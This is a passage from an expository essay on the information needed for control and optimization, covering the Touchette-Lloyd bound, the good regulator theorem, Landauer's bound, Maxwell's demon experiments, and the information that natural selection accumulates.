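5. Therefore H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + H(X) − H(X|C), and the last two terms equal I(X;C).

For example, suppose the state is a string of n bits, with all 2ⁿ strings equally likely, and the controller can only flip bits. Flipping a fixed set of bits keeps different strings different, so it leaves the entropy unchanged. Choosing the flips at random can't lower the entropy either, so ΔH_blind is 0. A controller that sees k of the bits can flip every 1 it sees, which leaves k zeros and n − k random bits. With 8 bits, 3 of them visible, the entropy falls from 8 bits to 5. The action reveals the 3 visible bits and nothing else, so the mutual information is also 3 bits, and no controller with that much information could do better.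 If the controller could also set the whole string to zero, it could remove all 8 bits of entropy without seeing any of the string, so ΔH_blind would be 8 bits.

Information doesn't guarantee a reduction, though. Suppose a bit is 1 a quarter of the time, and the controller flips it whenever a sensor reads 1. If the sensor is wrong a quarter of the time, its reading provides 0.14 bits of information, but after the controller acts, the bit is still 1 a quarter of the time.

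In some systems, every available action increases the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences grow. If these differences double at every step whatever the controller does, ΔH_blind is −1 bit, so the controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step just to keep the entropy from growing.

### The best blind reduction

The 2000 statement defines ΔH_blind only as the maximum fall in entropy under blind control. The 2004 paper specifies that this maximum is taken over every possible distribution of starting states. Step 2 of the proof depends on this, because the starting states that lead to one particular action usually have a different distribution from the starting states as a whole.

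*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a system in which the state and the action are both strings of 5 bits. If they match, the next state is 00000. If they don't, it is a random string other than 00000. Suppose the starting state is equally likely to be either of two strings. A controller that sees which one it is can always match it, so it uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. The best blind controller guesses one of the two strings and is wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits. If we used this result as ΔH_blind in the theorem, we would wrongly conclude that the controller with 1 bit of information must increase the entropy by at least 1.5 bits. The correct value of ΔH_blind is 0, which a blind controller achieves when the starting state is certain and it knows which action to take.

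Taking the maximum over all distributions makes the theorem true but can also make its bound weak. In another example from the guide, a mismatch leaves the state unchanged. ΔH_blind is now 1 bit, because a blind controller can merge two equally likely strings into one. A controller that sees the first four bits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy of a random string from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem implies that this controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, when it actually has 4. Testing it only on strings that end in 1 gives a better estimate, because the entropy then falls from 4 bits to 0, which implies at least 3 bits.

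### Predictable outcomes and chosen outcomes

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, as in the example of the jammed heater. Touchette and Lloyd consider limiting entropy necessary for control, but acknowledge that it isn't sufficient.

Wentworth asked whether a similar limit holds for reaching a chosen goal. He measured optimization by giving a system a random goal and counting how many bits the outcome reveals about the goal. A system that can produce any of eight outcomes on demand therefore performs 3 bits of optimization. He conjectured that a system that observes one more bit can perform at most one more bit of optimization.

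He then found a counterexample, building on suggestions from a commenter. An output channel can carry any million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise the output is all zeros. A sender who guesses the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and so averages about a billionth of a bit of optimization. A sender who has seen the password can perform a million bits of optimization. Even a one-bit password disproves the conjecture, since seeing it raises the average from about half a million bits to a million. Longer messages make the gain arbitrarily large.

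This is consistent with the Touchette-Lloyd theorem. A wrong password always produces zeros, so a sender who doesn't know the password can already make the output almost perfectly predictable. Knowing the password also lets the sender choose the output.

Replacing entropy with expected utility in the theorem doesn't fix this, because the result is true but uninformative. Expected utility is an average over pairs of starting states and actions, so no policy can gain more than the best single pair does. A blind controller that starts in that state and always takes that action achieves the same gain. The blind maximum is taken over all starting distributions, so it includes this case, and the bound holds without the information term. For the password, the theorem then implies only that nobody can do better than someone who knows the password.

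### Bounds that include a goal

The theorem in *Do-Divergence* avoids this problem by keeping the actual distribution of starting states. It compares a controller with a scrambled copy of itself, which takes the same actions equally often but ignores what it observes. Let O be the observations, A the actions, P the distribution of outcomes under the real controller and Q the distribution under the scrambled copy. Then

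D(P‖Q) ≤ I(A;O)

The proof compares the joint distributions of observations, actions and outcomes under the real controller and its copy. These differ only in the link between observations and actions, which the copy lacks, and the KL divergence between them is exactly I(A;O). The divergence can't be larger for the outcomes alone, by the same argument Wentworth used for optimization at a distance.

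The theorem takes its main example from physics, where Maxwell's demon opens and closes a tiny door to gather all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box. A demon that works the door without looking leaves each molecule equally likely to be on either side. All n molecules then end up on the chosen side with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a demon that always succeeds needs at least n bits of information. It doesn't have to track the whole gas, because watching the area near the door could be enough to collect those bits over time. (The energy cost of optimization and control is a separate question.)

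If a controller always reaches a target that its scrambled copy reaches with probability 2⁻ᵇ, it has b bits of optimization power relative to that baseline and needs at least b bits of information. A sender who reads the 50-bit password and delivers one fixed message scores 50 bits, however long the message is. The million bits in Wentworth's count come from the choice of message, which doesn't require observing anything.

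However, the scrambled copy can be a poor baseline. Suppose a program looks at pictures of cats and dogs, in equal numbers, and always labels them correctly. Its scrambled copy is right half the time, so the theorem correctly implies that the program uses at least 1 bit of information. But suppose the program could also accept an existing label that is right 99% of the time. A blind program that always accepted this label would do almost as well, so the 1 bit describes how the first program works, not how much information is needed to do the task well.

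In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a bound that uses the best blind policy instead. The goal is a probability distribution G over outcomes, and a policy's loss is D(G‖P), the divergence of its outcomes from that goal. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss is log₂ of one over the probability of success. All the variables must have finitely many possible values, but both the policy and the environment can involve chance. If X is the information available in the environment, a policy that meets the goal exactly satisfies

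I(X;A) ≥ the smallest loss that any blind policy can achieve

This follows from the do-divergence theorem. Because the policy's outcomes have exactly the distribution G, its scrambled copy has a loss of at most I(X;A). The best blind policy does at least as well as the copy, so its loss is also at most I(X;A). For a policy that falls short of the goal, I(X;A) must be at least the best blind loss minus both the policy's own loss and a correction that is zero when the policy meets the goal exactly. The full theorem also lets the baseline policy use some information Z, and I(X;A|Z) then measures only the information the other policy uses beyond Z.

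In one of the fellow's examples, it rains half the time, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay in. Success means going out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. No blind policy succeeds more than half the time, so the best blind loss is 1 bit, and anyone who always succeeds needs at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives no useful bound here, because someone who always stays in always fails, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable.

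Using a distribution as the goal also allows for unpredictable behaviour. A good poker player may need to raise, call and fold in certain proportions with the same hand, because opponents can exploit a fixed response. Under a measure based on entropy, this mixture would score as worse control than a fixed response.

To apply the bound, we need to know the best blind loss. If each outcome in the goal is possible under some action, we can approximate this loss as closely as we like with a standard algorithm. The algorithm starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly adjusts their probabilities. To run it, we need to know how the environment responds to actions, but not what is inside the controller.

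### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that it must have the same structure. This is stronger than claiming that a regulator needs information about the system, because such information isn't necessarily a model.

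In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator sees the system's state S and chooses a response R. S and R determine the outcome Z, and an optimal regulator makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, always using one of them would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, Conant and Ashby count the randomness as unnecessary complexity. A regulator that is both optimal and simple must therefore always give the same response in the same state.

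This is much less than the title claims. If the ferry ran along a cable that always brought it to the dock, a captain who never touched the wheel would count as a good regulator, because giving the same response to every current is also a fixed rule. But it would be odd to call this captain a model of the river. Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, criticizes the 1970 paper for making misleading claims and not stating clearly what it proves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) presents the idea of defining a model by its shared structure as valuable, but expresses doubt that the theorem applies to neural networks, because the theorem's assumptions are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

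Even a thermostat doesn't fit those assumptions. It responds to the outcome, the room's temperature, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator responds only to the disturbance. A commenter on Harwood's later work also objects that low entropy does nothing to ensure the right temperature. Harwood replies that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A room equally likely to be at any temperature from −25°C to 75°C averages a comfortable 25°C, but a better thermostat would keep it close to 25°C.

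In Wentworth's version, the regulator sees only an observation X, which gives partial information about the state S, instead of the whole state. If it maximizes expected utility and avoids needless randomness, its response depends only on the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probability of each state given the observation. For example, the captain must choose the same aim after two differently worded weather reports if they imply the same probabilities for the current.

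Harwood proves the same for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which also allows chance to affect the outcome. Wentworth had been unsure whether this would hold, because a regulator can maximize expected utility by choosing its response to each observation separately, but entropy depends on all the responses together. A regulator might make the outcome certain after each observation, but if different observations led to different outcomes, the overall entropy could still be high. Harwood's proof holds the responses to all other observations fixed. Mixing two responses to one observation then mixes two overall distributions of outcomes, and the mixture's entropy is at least as high as the lower of their two entropies.

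Both results describe only what the regulator does. A captain who looked up each report in a table could respond correctly without calculating any probabilities. Another theorem by Wentworth comes closer to requiring a model. In this theorem, the regulator has to store a summary of its observation before it learns which goal to pursue. Suppose the captain reads the weather report in the morning, writes a note, and only later learns which dock to land at and how bad each kind of miss would be. If the possible goals are varied enough, the note has to preserve everything the report implies about the current.

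*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) instead examines when an observer can describe a regulator as having a model. It treats each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that could accompany it. For example, "heater on" can be read as the belief that the room is cold. The paper proves that a system is a good regulator if and only if it has a consistent interpretation of this kind. The result applies to the thermostat, but the model depends partly on the observer, who can often find several that fit.

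### Knowing how the world works

Most of these bounds count information about a system's current state. A controller's design also has to suit the way the system responds, just as someone who reads a password also has to know where to enter it.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* estimates how much this other knowledge amounts to. Its model world is one long string of bits, with reversible laws that never destroy information. Even there, one observed bit can unlock an unlimited amount of optimization. But suppose the world has a million bits, and a lock lets someone swap 1,000 chosen bits into place. The rule for each swap needs four 20-bit addresses, so specifying all 1,000 rules takes 80,000 bits, far more than the amount of optimization. If the bits lie in neat rows, the same rules fit into about 90 bits, because a single instruction can be repeated along the row.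 A little knowledge can therefore have a large effect when the world is regular, or when someone has already built a lock.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about an environment's laws. Suppose the environment has n states and the agent has m possible actions in each. We start out knowing nothing about what the actions do, so we give equal weight to every possible set of transition probabilities. We then learn which policy earns the most reward, where the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same for all states. This gives us

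n · log₂ m bits

With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign an action to every state, and each is the only optimal policy in an equal share of the possible environments. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million policies, so learning which one is optimal provides 20 bits of information about the environment. This number doesn't depend on the reward function, because in almost every possible environment a single wrong action makes a policy suboptimal. The result applies only to perfectly optimal agents that see the full state. The 20 bits are also far from a complete description of the environment, since specifying its probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits.

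Richens and colleagues showed that more can be recovered from an agent with many goals. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* explains their method. They offer the agent a choice between two tasks, such as making an action succeed at least 70 times in 100 attempts or fewer than 70 times. A capable agent chooses the first task only if the action's chance of success is high enough, so varying the threshold gives an estimate of that chance. Repeating this for every action and every pair of states recovers the environment's laws from the agent's choices alone, and the estimates become more precise as the agent handles longer tasks.

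## The energy cost of optimization and control

A controller can reduce the uncertainty about one part of the world, but it can't reduce the total. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates this with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If you don't know how the switch is set and you force it to "saved", you remove one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system can't fall on average, so at least one bit of entropy has to go elsewhere. It could leave as one photon of waste heat that disappears into space.

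The bit can't vanish, because the basic laws of physics are reversible. As with the ball that comes to rest in a valley, the difference between the possible starting states is preserved elsewhere, so uncertainty about the switch becomes uncertainty about its surroundings.

Optimization is compatible with the second law because people care about some parts of a system, such as the switch, and not others, such as the photon. Yudkowsky describes life as moving entropy from things we care about to things we don't. He argues that if someone's preferences didn't distinguish between the two, the second law would prevent them from optimizing at all.

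### Landauer's bound

In physics, one bit of entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. To make up for one erased bit, we therefore need Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this bound in 1961 for computers, which constantly overwrite old data. A convenient unit for such small energies is kT, roughly the energy of random thermal motion, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Landauer's bound is 0.69 kT.

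Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a computer could export the entropy without releasing it as heat, by disordering something else, such as a row of tiny magnets that all started out pointing the same way.

Forcing the switch without looking at it is blind control. Touchette and Lloyd apply Landauer's argument to blind control in general. If a controller starts with no information about a system, any fall in the system's entropy requires at least an equal rise in the entropy of the controller and the environment. For example, setting eight random bits to zero without reading them produces at least 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, if all the entropy leaves as heat at room temperature.

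A controller that reads the bits can flip only the ones that need it. Flipping a bit is reversible, so it requires no minimum amount of energy. However, the controller's memory now contains eight random bits.

### Maxwell's demon and the Szilard engine

The demon that gathers a gas on one side of a box is a variant of one that James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1867. Maxwell's demon operates a door between two chambers, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber heats up while the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. The demon seems to get work out of a gas at a single temperature, which the second law forbids.

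Leo Szilard simplified the puzzle in 1929 to a box with a single molecule, kept at temperature T by its surroundings. The engine works as follows:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It measures which side the molecule is on and records the answer.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition to the far end.
4. It removes the partition, and the molecule again has the whole box.

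The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V. As the space available to it grows slowly from V/2 to V, the work it does is

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The energy comes from the surroundings, which supply heat to keep the molecule at the same temperature. The molecule returns to its initial state, but the demon's memory does not. The table shows the entropy in bits at each step, counting only the uncertainty about which half of the box the molecule is in and what the memory contains.

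| Stage | Molecule and memory together | Change in surroundings | Total | Net work gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with a blank memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the measurement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the expansion | 2 | −1 | 1 | kT ln 2 |
| After resetting the memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The measurement doesn't increase the total entropy because the record matches the molecule's position. After the expansion, the molecule can be anywhere, so the record is no longer correlated with its position and counts as a separate random bit. Erasing that bit takes at least as much work as the engine extracted.

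Physicists took decades to agree on this account. According to de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, Szilard knew that something in the cycle had to produce entropy, but didn't settle whether it was measuring, recording or forgetting. Léon Brillouin attributed the entropy to the measurement. Bennett then showed that a suitable mechanism could measure the molecule reversibly, which left the reset as the source of the entropy.

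The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object by describing a demon that runs one of two short programs, depending on where it finds the molecule. Each program is written for a known memory state, so it can return the memory to its starting state without seeming to erase anything. Bennett replies that the erasure happens where the two programs rejoin, because after that point nothing in the demon shows which program it ran. Earman and Norton also object that Landauer's principle follows from the second law, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the demon must fail. Bennett accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the law, but thinks it still explains what offsets the work the demon extracts.

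*Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2008) shows that either measurement or erasure can require the work. In its example, the memory is a particle in a box with two compartments, and the "0" compartment takes up four fifths of the volume. Resetting a random bit to 0 then needs no work on average, because the particle ends up with more room, which makes up for the lost bit. But recording the measurement takes kT ln 2 of work. Changing the sizes of the compartments shifts work from one step to the other without changing the total. The argument hasn't entirely ended, as the title of *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) shows.

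### How much work a measurement is worth

Sagawa and Ueda also proved a limit on the work that any feedback controller can extract at a single temperature:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 · I

Here ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, the energy it has available for work at that temperature, and I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement, in bits. An engine that returns to its starting state has ΔF = 0, so it can extract at most kT ln 2 of work per bit. Sagawa and Ueda show that measuring and erasing together require at least kT ln 2 · I of work, so the information yields no net gain in work.

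If the demon's measurement is wrong one time in four, it provides 0.19 bits of information. Letting the partition go all the way to the end would sometimes mean trying to compress the molecule into zero volume. The demon does better to stop the partition when the side where it expects the molecule fills three quarters of the box. When the demon is right, it gains kT ln 1.5, or 0.41 kT, of work. When it is wrong, it compresses the molecule into half its previous space, which uses 0.69 kT of work. The average gain is 0.13 kT, which is exactly the limit for 0.19 bits.

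Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, explain that when a controller acts repeatedly, a new measurement lowers the system's entropy further only if it adds information that the controller couldn't have worked out from its earlier actions. Redundant records also take less energy to erase. The physicist Wojciech Zurek showed that Maxwell's demon can compress its memory reversibly first, so the minimum energy needed to erase it depends on the length of the compressed record.

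### Experiments that turn information into work

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) built the first working version of Szilard's idea, described in *Information heat engine*. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could rotate. Electric fields made some angles more favourable than others, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Random collisions with water molecules sometimes knocked the beads up a step, but more often down.

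Every 44 milliseconds, a computer used a camera image to measure the angle of the beads. If they had moved far enough up, it switched the fields so that they would settle on a higher step instead of falling back. When the switch came 1.1 milliseconds after the measurement, the beads climbed steadily. With a long enough delay, they went down the stairs because the measurement was out of date.

The beads were in the right region in 5.9% of cycles, so a measurement provided 0.32 bits, which allows a gain of at most 0.22 kT. The beads gained 0.062 kT more per cycle than the work the fields did on them, or 28% of that limit. This excludes the energy the demon used. If the computer and camera used 100 watts, they consumed 4.4 joules per cycle, while the beads gained less than 10⁻²¹ joules.

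Later engines use other materials. De Oliveira Junior and colleagues describe one in which the "molecule" is an extra electron on one of two metal islands. It extracted kT ln 2 per bit with a fidelity of 75%. The engine in *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) uses measurements to compress a whole suspension of particles, then extracts mechanical work as the suspension expands. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) includes the energy needed to reset the memory in its calculation of efficiency, but leaves building the reset into the device for future work.

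### Erasing a bit, slowly and quickly

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of the first direct test of Landauer's bound, made in 2012. The memory was a glass bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points held the bead in one of two wells, which represented 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards the 0 well, and raised the barrier again.

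The slower they dragged the bead, the less heat it produced. For a drag that lasted τ seconds, the average heat was about

(0.69 + 8.15/τ) kT

This is 2.3 kT for a five-second erasure and 1.5 kT for a ten-second one. When the first number was fitted instead of fixed in advance, the best fit was 0.72, close to Landauer's 0.69. The bound applies only to averages. Some individual erasures produced less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions pushed the bead the right way.

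The averages include only runs in which the bead ended in the correct well. The bead sometimes escaped while the barrier was rising, so at most about 95% of attempts at complete erasure succeeded. The minimum heat is lower when erasure is incomplete. In one set of runs with 80% success, the minimum was 0.19 kT, and the average heat over all runs was 0.26 kT.

Moving something faster takes more work because of friction. Pulling a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed. Moving it a distance d in time τ therefore takes a force γd/τ, where γ measures the friction, and work of γd²/τ. Halving the time doubles this work. By precisely controlling the shape of the wells, the experiment in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reached the theoretical minimum dissipation for a given duration, including for erasure.

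Most devices don't allow full control. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculate the minimum energy needed for erasure when an operator can only tilt the wells and change their curvature. For very fast erasure that almost always succeeds, this minimum is twice what full control requires, because the restricted controls have to move all of the probability instead of only the half that is on the wrong side.

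Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) tested much faster erasures in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. Their memory was a tiny springy beam that vibrates 1,090 times a second and represents 0 or 1 by which side it is on. An erasure that lasted 20 vibrations, or 18 milliseconds, took about 0.9 kT of work. When an erasure lasted less than about two milliseconds, the beam didn't have time to pass its heat to the air. Squeezing two possibilities into one then doubles the beam's temperature, which raises the minimum work from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, not counting friction.

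The researchers trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find better ways to quickly erase the bit stored in it. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the network's method needed about a quarter of the work of a simple method. Barros and colleagues estimate that even an ideal method would need about 2.1 kT at this speed, three times Landauer's bound. The network's method also failed in at most about 1% of attempts at speeds where the simple method broke down.

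### Why a bit of optimization has no fixed price

Achieving 20 bits of optimization power does not necessarily require at least 20 times Landauer's bound, or 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, because the two kinds of bit measure different things. Optimization power depends on how likely an outcome at least as good as the one achieved was under the baseline, while Landauer's bound depends on how much uncertainty about the physical state is removed.

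The two numbers are equal for Yudkowsky's switch only because both settings are equally likely. Suppose instead that the switch is almost certainly set to "destroyed", with one chance in a million that it isn't. If the baseline is to leave it alone, a saved world scores 19.9 bits. Flipping the switch will almost certainly achieve this, and because a flip is reversible, in principle it uses no energy. A mechanism that forces the switch to "saved" from either setting releases at least one bit's worth of heat, even if you know the setting. Bennett compares this waste to letting a gas expand without doing any work and then having to compress it again.

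At the other extreme, someone could boil a litre of water and pour it away. Heating the water from 20°C to 100°C takes about 335,000 joules and increases its entropy by about 10²⁶ bits. If nobody's ranking of outcomes depends on the water, this achieves zero bits of optimization.

Finding a good option doesn't take a fixed amount of energy either. Bennett points out that any deterministic computation can run as a series of reversible steps, provided it keeps a copy of its input. The delivery program that searched for the shortest of 1.8 million routes discards nearly every route it tries, but it could do this without irreversible erasure. It could find the shortest route, copy the answer to blank memory and then run backwards to clear its intermediate results. If it ran slowly enough on ideal hardware, the heat per step could be as close to zero as we like.

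### What computers and brains spend

Real machines use far more energy than these limits require. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation discards 16 bits, Landauer's bound is 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, so the chip uses about 15 million times the minimum.

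The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on one signal per second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 70 million times the bound for erasing one bit at body temperature. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how many bits a signal erases, if any.

Some molecular machinery comes much closer. Bennett gives the example of copying DNA into RNA, a step in making proteins. Cells seem to do this through chemical reactions that are reversible in practice as well as in principle.

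## Natural selection and the information it accumulates

Natural selection produced this efficient machinery in cells. It is selection in Demski's sense, and it optimizes without an agent, a stored goal or a plan. It needs only individuals that differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Variants that help their carriers reproduce then become more common.

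### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts. If z is the trait and w is an individual's number of offspring, with an average of w̄, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The covariance in the first part is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. In the second part, Δz is the average trait value of an individual's offspring minus the individual's own value, so this part measures imperfect inheritance.

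Suppose half the aphids in a colony are green and half are red, and they reproduce without mating. A green aphid leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average and a red one leaves 0.8. Let z be 1 for green and 0 for red, so that its average is the share of green aphids. The covariance between z and the number of offspring is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, so the share of green aphids rises from 50% to 60%. If one in twenty offspring of green aphids is red, the second part is −0.03 and the share rises only to 57%.

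The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population. It doesn't explain why green aphids do better, and predicting another generation requires a new covariance. If w counts actual offspring, the covariance also includes the effects of luck.

According to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930), selection raises average fitness in each generation by the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Fitness here is the expected number of surviving offspring, and the additive variance is the part that comes from the separate average effects of genes. Aphids that don't mate pass on all their genes together, so for them the whole genetic variance counts. Suppose half the aphids have a fitness of 1.2 and half have 0.8, so average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. With perfect inheritance, the fitter type makes up 60% of the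 next generation, and average fitness rises to 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, as the theorem predicts.

This calculation keeps the fitness of each type fixed. If the plant can't feed more aphids than before, average fitness has to fall back to 1, and the fitness of green aphids falls to about 1.15 and that of red ones to about 0.77. Fisher treated such losses as a deterioration of the environment, separate from the effect of selection.

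*Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) derives Fisher's fundamental theorem from the information that a population captures about its environment. Selection can't change a trait quickly if fitness hardly varies, because the covariance between the trait and fitness can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on how fast any observable quantity can change, with separate contributions from selection and mutation.

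### Bits and deaths

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured selection in bits. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Without selection, a variant's frequency still changes because some carriers happen to leave more offspring than others, which biologists call genetic drift. The probability that drift alone will eventually spread a variant to the whole population (fixation) equals its current frequency p. So a variant that selection takes from frequency p to fixation contributes

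log₂(1/p) bits

This is Yudkowsky's formula with drift as the baseline. A variant that starts in one individual in 10,000 contributes 13.3 bits.

The rate depends on how many deaths a population can afford. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, retrace the argument that J. B. S. Haldane made in 1957. Take a population of constant size N, with one copy of each gene per individual, and suppose that individuals without a new variant are less likely to survive by a small fraction s. In each generation, s(1 − p)N individuals die because they lack the variant, while its frequency rises by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing the first number by the second gives N/p deaths per unit of frequency. Adding these up from the starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives

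cost of selection = N · ln(1/p₀) deaths

The advantage s cancels out because a weaker advantage only spreads the same number of deaths over more generations. For p₀ = 1/10,000, the total is 9.2N deaths, or 18.4N in a typical case with two copies of each gene. Haldane allowed for 30N deaths and assumed that selection could account for at most about 0.1N per generation, so he concluded that a population could replace one gene variant about every 300 generations.

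Together, the two formulas imply that each bit requires 0.69N selective deaths. Kimura took the deaths per generation to be 0.199N, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago, which roughly matches this rate at one generation a year. The figure of 0.199 came from his hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates and other genetic parameters to minimize the total loss of fitness, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that hypothesis.

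Haldane's limit seemed too low to account for the observed differences between species' proteins, which led Kimura to propose that most of those differences are neutral and spread by drift. But Warren Ewens found that the limit relied on a flawed comparison between the average individual and one that carries every beneficial variant, which probably doesn't exist. Using the best individual likely to be present reduces the interval between substitutions to about 20 generations when each variant gives a 1% advantage.

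Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided this comparison by starting from the supply of surplus offspring. If each adult has k offspring available for selection to act on, and p₀ is the starting frequency, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln k generations apart. With k = 1.1, Haldane's 10% assumption, the minimum is 97 generations. In Kimura's units, the limit is log₂ k bits per generation whatever the starting frequency, which is 0.14 bits for k = 1.1 and 1 bit for k = 2.

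Matheson and colleagues tested the 10% assumption on data from 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, which other researchers had grown in eight environments. In every environment, selection accounted for far more than 10% of deaths. The plants weren't growing in natural conditions, but the result removes much of the reason for such a low limit.

### A cap on the genome that failed

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair has n offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. This equals log₂ k, since each parent accounts for half of the pair's offspring. Worden counts information in observable traits. A species gains one bit when a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members becomes entirely blue-eyed, or when the spread of its members' weights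 halves. He uses the limit to argue that the human brain can contain at most a few percent more design information than the brains of other primates.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, used the same reasoning to cap the size of a useful genome. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has picked one in eight, which is 3 bits. He put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit. Copying errors affect about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death, however mild its effect, because a milder mutation spreads further before it causes a death. Selection could then protect only about 10⁸ bases, or 25 megabytes, from decay. The human genome has 3 billion bases, so most of it would have to be junk.

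He then tested the argument with a simulation, which didn't give the expected result. A summary on LessWrong, which hosts the essay, explains that one death can remove many mutations at once. Suppose a genome has G useful sites and an error rate of μ per site. Copying adds about μG harmful mutations per individual in each generation. With random mating, the number of mutations varies among individuals by roughly √G, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about that much. Mutation and selection balance when μG is about √G, which allows G to be as large as 1/μ², or 10¹⁶ sites. This assumes that selection always removes the worst half, but the limit is far above 3 billion.

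The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. If a program grows partly by random changes and partly by copying its own code, and a programmer can choose only K bits, far more than K bits of the final program may do something useful. Yudkowsky agreed that a duplicated gene can add useful DNA faster than one bit per generation, but replied that selection still has to protect every useful base from copying errors.

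### What sex adds

In *Why have sex? Information acquisition and evolution*, MacKay (2002) modelled a genome as G bits, each good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good bits. Each pair of parents has four children, and the fitter half of all the children become the next parents.

Take a genome of 10,000 bits, half of them good. Two parents differ at about 5,000 sites, and at each of these the child gets the good or the bad version at random. Children therefore vary widely, but their average is the same as their parents'. Random mutation also produces variety, but once most bits are good, it usually does harm. Across the whole population, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of about 39, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 31. In general, if f is the fraction of good bits,

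gain per generation ≈ 0.62 · √(f(1 − f)G)

After about 250 generations, every bit is good. Without sex, MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation at most.

Worden objects that a count of good bits isn't a measure of information, but the conflict remains under Kimura's measure. Each of the 10,000 sites goes from a frequency of one half to fixation, which contributes one bit, so the average rate is 40 bits per generation. Worden's formula gives a limit of only one bit per generation when each pair has four children.

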